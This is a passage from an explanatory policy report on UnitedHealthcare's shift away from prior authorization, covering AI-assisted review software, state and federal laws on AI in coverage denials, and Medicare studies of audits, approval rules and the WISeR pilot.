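| Chooses whom to review | nH Predict helping to set review dates, or the 2026 plan to find unusual providers | No |
| Recommends a refusal | An alert suggesting that a patient is ready to go home | No |
| Refuses care | Ending coverage without a person's decision | Yes, if the company counts the software as AI |

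UnitedHealth's defense in court goes further than Noel did. If medical directors do not rely on nH Predict at all, it does not meaningfully recommend denials to them. But the company has not made this defense for all its software.

If doctors make every refusal, a company can truthfully say that AI refuses nobody, but its software can still change the number of refusals by choosing which cases the doctors review. For example, if doctors refuse 10% of the cases they examine, they will refuse 20 when the software sends them 200 cases and 40 when the company adjusts it to send 400 similar cases.

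The 2026 plan uses software at this stage too, but applies it to providers instead of patients. Two cardiologists might keep equally thin records for equally expensive tests. If the software flags only one of them, an auditor may read her records and demand money back, while the other keeps his payment. Even though the auditor made the decision and applied the right standard, the software determined which doctor lost money. ALERT worked in much the same way with therapy patients.

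### What the laws on AI cover

Several states now require a human clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds. Software that insurers use in these reviews must consider the patient's own circumstances and can't rely only on group data. Texas's SB 815 took effect in September 2025 and bars automated systems from making a denial even in part, so it may also restrict software that recommends denials. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment. Maryland and Nebraska also passed laws on the subject in 2025.

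In Medicare Advantage, federal rules apply instead. CMS told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm may assist with a coverage decision, but the decision must rest on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In an example very close to nH Predict, CMS said software may predict how long a patient will stay, but the insurer can't end coverage on that prediction alone. CMS proposed further safeguards on AI in December 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

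| Rule | Does it limit software that picks providers for review? | Does it cover claims refused after treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Probably not, unless the software also assesses whether patients needed care | Yes, if the reason is medical necessity |
| Texas, SB 815 | No, and it expressly allows software for fraud detection | Yes, if the reason is medical necessity |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | No | Yes, if the reason is medical necessity |
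| Federal Medicare Advantage rules | No | Yes, if the reason is medical necessity |

An insurer could therefore use AI to choose which cardiologists to audit in any of these states. A clinician would have to make the decision if the insurer then refused to pay for an echocardiogram because the patient did not need it. These requirements would generally not apply if the clinic had used the wrong code or billed for a better-paid service than it provided. Much of what billing analytics finds is likely to be coding and billing problems like these.

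The state laws also miss most of UnitedHealthcare's commercial members, who are in plans whose claims employers pay themselves.

Dropping prior authorization can remove a legal protection. Under the Medicare Advantage rules, an insurer that approved a service in advance generally can't refuse payment later for lack of medical necessity, unless it has good cause to reopen the case or evidence of fraud. A doctor who no longer needs approval doesn't get that protection automatically. The doctor can still ask for a decision in advance, but then the office has to send requests as it did before.

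### The Texas investigation and the company's audit

In October 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into UnitedHealth, alleging "deceptive and unlawful practices" that keep Texans from getting medically necessary care. One allegation is that the company pays nursing homes to keep its members out of the hospital (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). Paxton sent the company civil investigative demands, legal orders to hand over evidence before any lawsuit.

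Paxton has not proved these allegations, and they do not seem to concern billing analytics. But one of the laws he cited, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, deals with misleading consumers. A state could in principle use such a law to challenge an assurance about AI that was literally true but misled patients.

UnitedHealth has also commissioned reviews of itself. UnitedHealth Group's *A message from our CEO* describes earlier work by two consulting firms, FTI Consulting and Analysis Group, including work on how the company assesses health risks in Medicare Advantage. The audit UnitedHealth published on November 12, 2026, examined how UnitedHealthcare writes the medical policies that its reviewers use. Pifer Parduhn reported that the audit found only minor problems but did not examine how the reviewers apply the policies.

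An insurer can apply a sound policy badly. UnitedHealth's policy for nursing facilities might correctly cover patients who need daily skilled care, but a hurried reviewer might wrongly decide that a patient like Lokken no longer needs it. To find out how often this happens, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. For the 2026 plan, they would also need a sample of the providers the software flagged and some it did not.

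## Medicare's evidence on checking before treatment or after it

UnitedHealthcare's cut is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects, but Medicare has tried similar checks on a large scale. It introduced some in only a few states at first, and others applied to some patients by chance, so economists can compare people who faced a check with similar people who did not.

### Ambulance rides to dialysis

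People with kidney failure usually visit a clinic three times a week for dialysis. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient has no other safe way to travel. For years, ambulance companies also billed for patients who could have gone by car, and prosecutors accused some companies of paying patients to ride. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on nonemergency ambulance rides for dialysis patients between 2003 and 2017 (Eliason, League and colleagues, *Ambulance Taxis*, 2025).

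The government and whistleblowers filed 69 lawsuits over these rides. Medicare began requiring prior authorization for them in three states in December 2014, and in five more and Washington, D.C., in January 2016. Eliason and colleagues compared payments in federal court districts before and after each kind of action, using other districts to estimate what would have happened without it.

| What happened in the district | Medicare's payments for the rides over the next two years |
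|---|---|
| Prior authorization began | Fell 68% |
| First criminal case | Fell 19% |
| First civil case | No clear change |

The 19% estimate is statistically uncertain, but prior authorization clearly had a far larger effect than the lawsuits. A fraudulent company had only about a 2% chance of facing criminal charges and a 4% chance of a civil suit. Even when the government won, it often couldn't collect, because the company had spent the money or closed. Eliason and colleagues estimate that such a company took in $5.4 million on average and could expect to lose about $72,000 to lawsuits. Prior authorization kept the money from reaching the company. Medicare refused 65% of requests in 2015, and many companies left the business.

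The patients' health does not seem to have suffered. Hospital stays and deaths did not measurably rise, and the data rule out a drop of 0.6% or more in dialysis sessions. The researchers also found no sign of harm among patients who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the rule. These measures don't count the trouble and expense of finding another ride.

Another evaluation, which covered 1.7 million people, similarly found that spending on the rides fell 77% and total Medicare spending per person fell 2.4%, according to *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a review by AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers.

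These results apply poorly to echocardiograms. Many of the ambulance rides were fraudulent, the coverage rule was fairly simple, and most patients who lost their rides could travel another way. Cardiologists mostly bill honestly, and a patient who can't get an echocardiogram may have no good substitute. UnitedHealthcare also approves about 92% of requests, while Medicare at first refused most of the ambulance requests.

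The study also compared prior authorization with lawsuits, which are much rarer than an insurer's audits and harder to succeed with. UnitedHealthcare can demand money back from a cardiology practice without proving fraud in court, and a practice that wants to keep treating the insurer's members can't easily disappear with the money.

### Audits of hospital stays

Medicare's audits of hospitals are much closer to what UnitedHealthcare might do. In 2011, Medicare began letting private contractors look for patients whom hospitals had admitted unnecessarily, often for only a day or two. The contractors' software flagged suspicious claims, and then a nurse or medical coder usually read the patient's records. If the patient hadn't needed to be in the hospital, Medicare took back its payment and gave the contractor 9% to 12.5% of the money. Reviewers found nothing wrong with 57% of the claims they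 read in 2011.

Some contractors audited far more than others. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, used this difference to study 510 hospitals near the borders between the contractors' regions, where neighboring hospitals faced very different chances of an audit. When contractors audited one more admission in every 100, hospitals admitted about 2% fewer Medicare patients by 2012, and almost 5% fewer for short stays.

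For each hospital with that extra audit per 100 admissions, Medicare paid the contractors about $88,000 by 2015. It kept about $232,000 in reclaimed payments and saved roughly $1.85 million more because the hospital admitted fewer patients. Medicare therefore saved about $24 for each dollar it spent, with 89% of the savings coming from deterrence. The reclaimed payments alone returned less than $3 per dollar.

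These figures assume that Medicare gave back 68% of the reclaimed money after hospitals appealed. If it had kept all of the money, the return would have been $29 per dollar, with 72% from deterrence. In either case, the net saving may be smaller, because hospitals kept some patients for observation instead of admitting them, and Medicare pays for observation too.

Shi used a 2013 rule to test whether these audits harmed patients. The rule protected a stay from the audits if it lasted past two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival at the emergency room. Someone who arrived at 11 p.m. would pass two midnights sooner than someone who arrived at 1 a.m., so hospitals had more reason to avoid admitting the patient who arrived at 1 a.m.

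In Florida, hospitals became slightly less likely to admit people who arrived just after midnight, but those people were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This was true even of moderately ill patients, whose chance of admission fell by as much as 25%. The data don't include deaths or any harm that didn't send the patient back to a hospital.

The audits led hospitals to spend $178 to $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Hospitals spent most of this in the first year, probably on software and staff training to check whether admissions met Medicare's rules.

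This is the strongest evidence that checks after treatment can restrain providers who aren't committing fraud. The hospitals were arguing with Medicare over whether care was medically necessary, as a cardiologist might with UnitedHealthcare. The audits also changed what hospitals did for later patients. If audits of outpatient surgery worked the same way, they might spare some people unnecessary operations.

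Echocardiograms are harder to audit profitably than hospital stays because each one costs less. A contractor that keeps 10% of what it recovers earns about $860 for recovering the payment for a typical $8,600 hospital stay, but $50 for a $500 test. Reading the records for the test may cost nearly as much as reading those for the stay. An insurer could read a few records and apply the result to all of a practice's echocardiograms, but doctors would probably fight that harder.

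Hospitals also had reason to think any short stay might be audited. If UnitedHealthcare contacts only outliers, a cardiologist who orders about as many tests as her peers has little to fear, so the deterrent could be much weaker.

### Approval for prescription drugs

Private insurers run Medicare's drug plans, and Medicare assigns many low-income people to a plan at random if they don't choose one. Some of these plans require approval for a drug that others cover without it. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, used the random assignment to compare people whose plans required approval for a drug with otherwise similar people whose plans didn't.

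Requiring approval reduced the use of a drug by 27%. About half of the patients who didn't take the drug because of the requirement switched to a related one, and the other half took neither. Without any approval rules, drug spending would have been $96 higher per person per year, while doctors' offices and insurers would have saved about $10 in paperwork.

Whether the rules were worthwhile depends on how much the drugs would have helped the patients who went without them. The researchers estimated this from how much people's use of drugs rose when the drugs became almost free to them. They considered one case in which the rules stopped only the patients who valued the drugs least, and another in which they stopped patients at random.

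| Per person per year | Rules stop those who value the drugs least | Rules stop patients at random |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drug spending saved | $96 | $96 |
| Paperwork | −$10 | −$10 |
| Value of the missing drugs to patients | −$56 | −$207 |
| Simple total | $30 | −$121 |

The rules saved money, but the loss to patients may have been larger than the savings. Patients' willingness to pay for a drug is also an imperfect guide to its effect on their health. Brot and colleagues tried to measure health directly, but the results were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a real benefit.

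The evidence of harm is clearer for cancer drugs. AcademyHealth describes a study by Kyle and Keating of Medicare patients who were stable on cancer pills when their plan began requiring approval. Their next refill was delayed by about 10 days on average, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months rose sevenfold.

The drug study found that approval rules saved money overall because insurers applied them mostly to expensive drugs that few people take. If insurers had required approval for every drug, the extra paperwork would have cost more than it saved. The same reasoning applies to echocardiograms and surgery, so if the aim is to save money, the study supports UnitedHealthcare's decision to stop requiring approval for many routine procedures while still reviewing costly injected drugs. But the 27% figure may not apply to tests and operations, which often have no close, cheaper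 substitute.

### A spending limit on physical therapy

Medicare has more direct evidence on therapy. In 2006, it set a yearly limit of $1,740 per patient on physical and speech therapy, enough for about 11 weeks of physical therapy. Therapists could exceed the limit by adding a code to the claim certifying that their records showed a medical need. Medicare then decided whether to pay.

In *Screening Through Soft Spending Limits*, Gandhi and Shi (2025) found that the limit reduced physical therapy spending by 8%. About 58% of the savings came from refusals and the rest from patients who stopped before reaching the limit. They found no increase in hospital visits, nursing home stays or the use of alternatives such as opioids.

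Medicare was more likely to refuse therapy to patients who seemed to need it less. Deterrence saved money, but patients with greater needs cut back about as much as the rest, so it did not direct therapy to the people who needed it most.

Patients at small practices were 55% more likely to face a refusal than patients with similar needs at large practices, mainly because small practices were slower to learn what paperwork Medicare required. Low-income and minority patients faced more refusals because they were more likely to use small practices.

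Gandhi and Shi's results should carry over fairly well to UnitedHealthcare's checks on physical therapy, where overuse usually means too many visits rather than fraud. If the company flags therapists by visits per patient, some will probably shorten treatment for patients who still need it. Small practices may also lose more audits simply because they keep poorer records. UnitedHealthcare could reduce this problem by telling therapists what their records should include before it demands money back.

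### Letters to doctors who prescribe more than their peers

Tim Noel's plan to talk to outliers closely resembles two randomized trials that the economist Adam Sacarny and colleagues ran with Medicare. In the earlier trial, published in 2016, Medicare sent letters telling doctors that they prescribed far more addictive drugs, such as opioids, than their peers. The researchers detected no effect on prescribing.

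The later trial concerned quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often prescribe to older people for conditions it isn't known to help. Medicare chose the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most, about 5% of those who prescribed it. Half received letters comparing them with their peers, and the rest a placebo letter. Over nine months, doctors who got the comparison letters prescribed about 11% less quetiapine than the others. The effect lasted at least two years, according to eHealth Initiative's *Reducing Overprescribing Through Peer Comparison Letters* (2018).

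Medicare had made the letters harder to ignore by sending three instead of one, focusing on a single drug rather than a broad group, and mentioning that it might review the doctor's prescribing. J-PAL's *The Effect of Informative Letters on the Prescription and Receipt of Seroquel* (Seroquel is quetiapine's brand name) calls them "strongly-worded". The threat of a review may explain much of the difference, but the trials can't show which change mattered because Medicare changed the letters in several ways and also changed the drug.

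The federal Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) tracked 89,500 of the doctors' patients and reported no detectable harm. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reported that patients did not switch to other antipsychotics and that hospital use and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the letters also reduced prescribing to patients whose conditions quetiapine is meant to treat, although those patients did not end up in the hospital more often.

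UnitedHealthcare's conversations could work better than letters, because a doctor can explain an unusual practice and the company can demand money back. But doctors earn nothing extra by prescribing quetiapine, while a cardiology practice may earn a fee for every echocardiogram it performs. Surgeons and therapists also lose income if they do less, so these providers may need a stronger reason to change than a comparison with their peers.

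Noel wants UnitedHealthcare's new approach to be less abrasive, but if the threat of a review is what makes such contacts work, a friendly call with no consequences could have as little effect as the letters about opioids.

### WISeR: new approvals in Original Medicare

On January 1, 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It adds prior authorization to Original Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The affected services include nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain, some back and neck operations, and skin substitutes, which are bandage-like products for wounds. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) counts 41 services. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that Medicare postponed two others, which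 made up less than 1% of spending on the planned list.

Providers can choose whether to request approval before treatment, according to *CMMI Releases New Prior Authorization Model for Medicare*, from the medical school association AAMC. If they don't, a contractor can check the claim after treatment but before Medicare pays. A surgeon who skips the request avoids the wait but risks not being paid for the operation.

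Six technology companies handle the reviews with the help of AI. A company can earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). A WISeR contractor can therefore profit from a refusal that leaves a patient untreated, whereas the hospital auditors earned a share of the money they recovered after patients had already had their care.

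Medicare built in two main safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal, and the contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The appeal rule may not restrain contractors much if few patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, patients appeal only 11.5% of refusals, according to AcademyHealth.

### Complaints and early results

The launch went badly. Hanson reports that between January and March, Medicare wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusals. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that some doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous". Federal officials replied that prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs.

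The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the program's records and released about 1,000 pages in September. According to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the records describe widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients. Those reports don't show how many patients were harmed.

In June, Democrats in Congress asked Medicare for more data on its AI prior authorization pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate rejected their attempt to end the pilot in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

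The first measured results appeared in October. Levin-Scherz reports that Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with others over the pilot's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

The figures include patients who aren't in Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients could be larger. But the early backlogs may have only delayed some of the missing procedures. The results also don't show how many of those procedures patients needed. Nor do they show what effect AI had, since nobody compared the contractors with reviewers who did the same work without it.

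WISeR is more relevant than the ambulance study to outpatient surgery, because surgeons and contractors often disagree about whether a patient needs an operation. It is less relevant to echocardiograms, because Medicare chose services for WISeR that it suspected were wasteful.

### Why Medicare added approvals while insurers dropped them

Medicare announced WISeR in June 2025, within days of celebrating the insurers' pledge to cut prior authorization. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, calls the timing ironic. But prior authorization was already far more common in Medicare Advantage than in Original Medicare. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly two prior authorization decisions per member, while Original Medicare made about one for every 50 people.

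Original Medicare pays providers for each service, so they can earn more by providing more care. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a set payment for each member, so they can gain by refusing care. The government therefore has reason to worry about too few checks in Original Medicare and too many in Medicare Advantage.

Skin substitutes are the best example of what can go wrong without checks. Original Medicare's spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. AcademyHealth reports that Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted them, spent about 93% less on them for similar patients. An insurer that ended prior authorization for such a product would take a large risk. Spending on ordinary echocardiograms is much less likely to rise like that, because they are cheap and already common.

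### What happens when a requirement ends

Most of this research measures what happened when Medicare added a check, while UnitedHealthcare is removing one. Use of care may not return to its old level after a check is removed. When Medicare scaled back its hospital audits in 2014, admissions did not recover, at least through 2015. Hospitals had already changed how they decided whom to admit, and they knew Medicare might audit those stays later.

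Few studies have examined the effects of removing prior authorization. Several state Medicaid programs dropped it for buprenorphine, a drug that treats opioid addiction. One study found that prescriptions rose, but a larger study of 23 states found no substantial change overall, according to AcademyHealth. Many patients who need buprenorphine have trouble finding a doctor who will prescribe it, so ending the paperwork may not have been enough to increase its use. A cardiology practice with its own ultrasound machine doesn't have that obstacle, so its echocardiogram orders could rise more.
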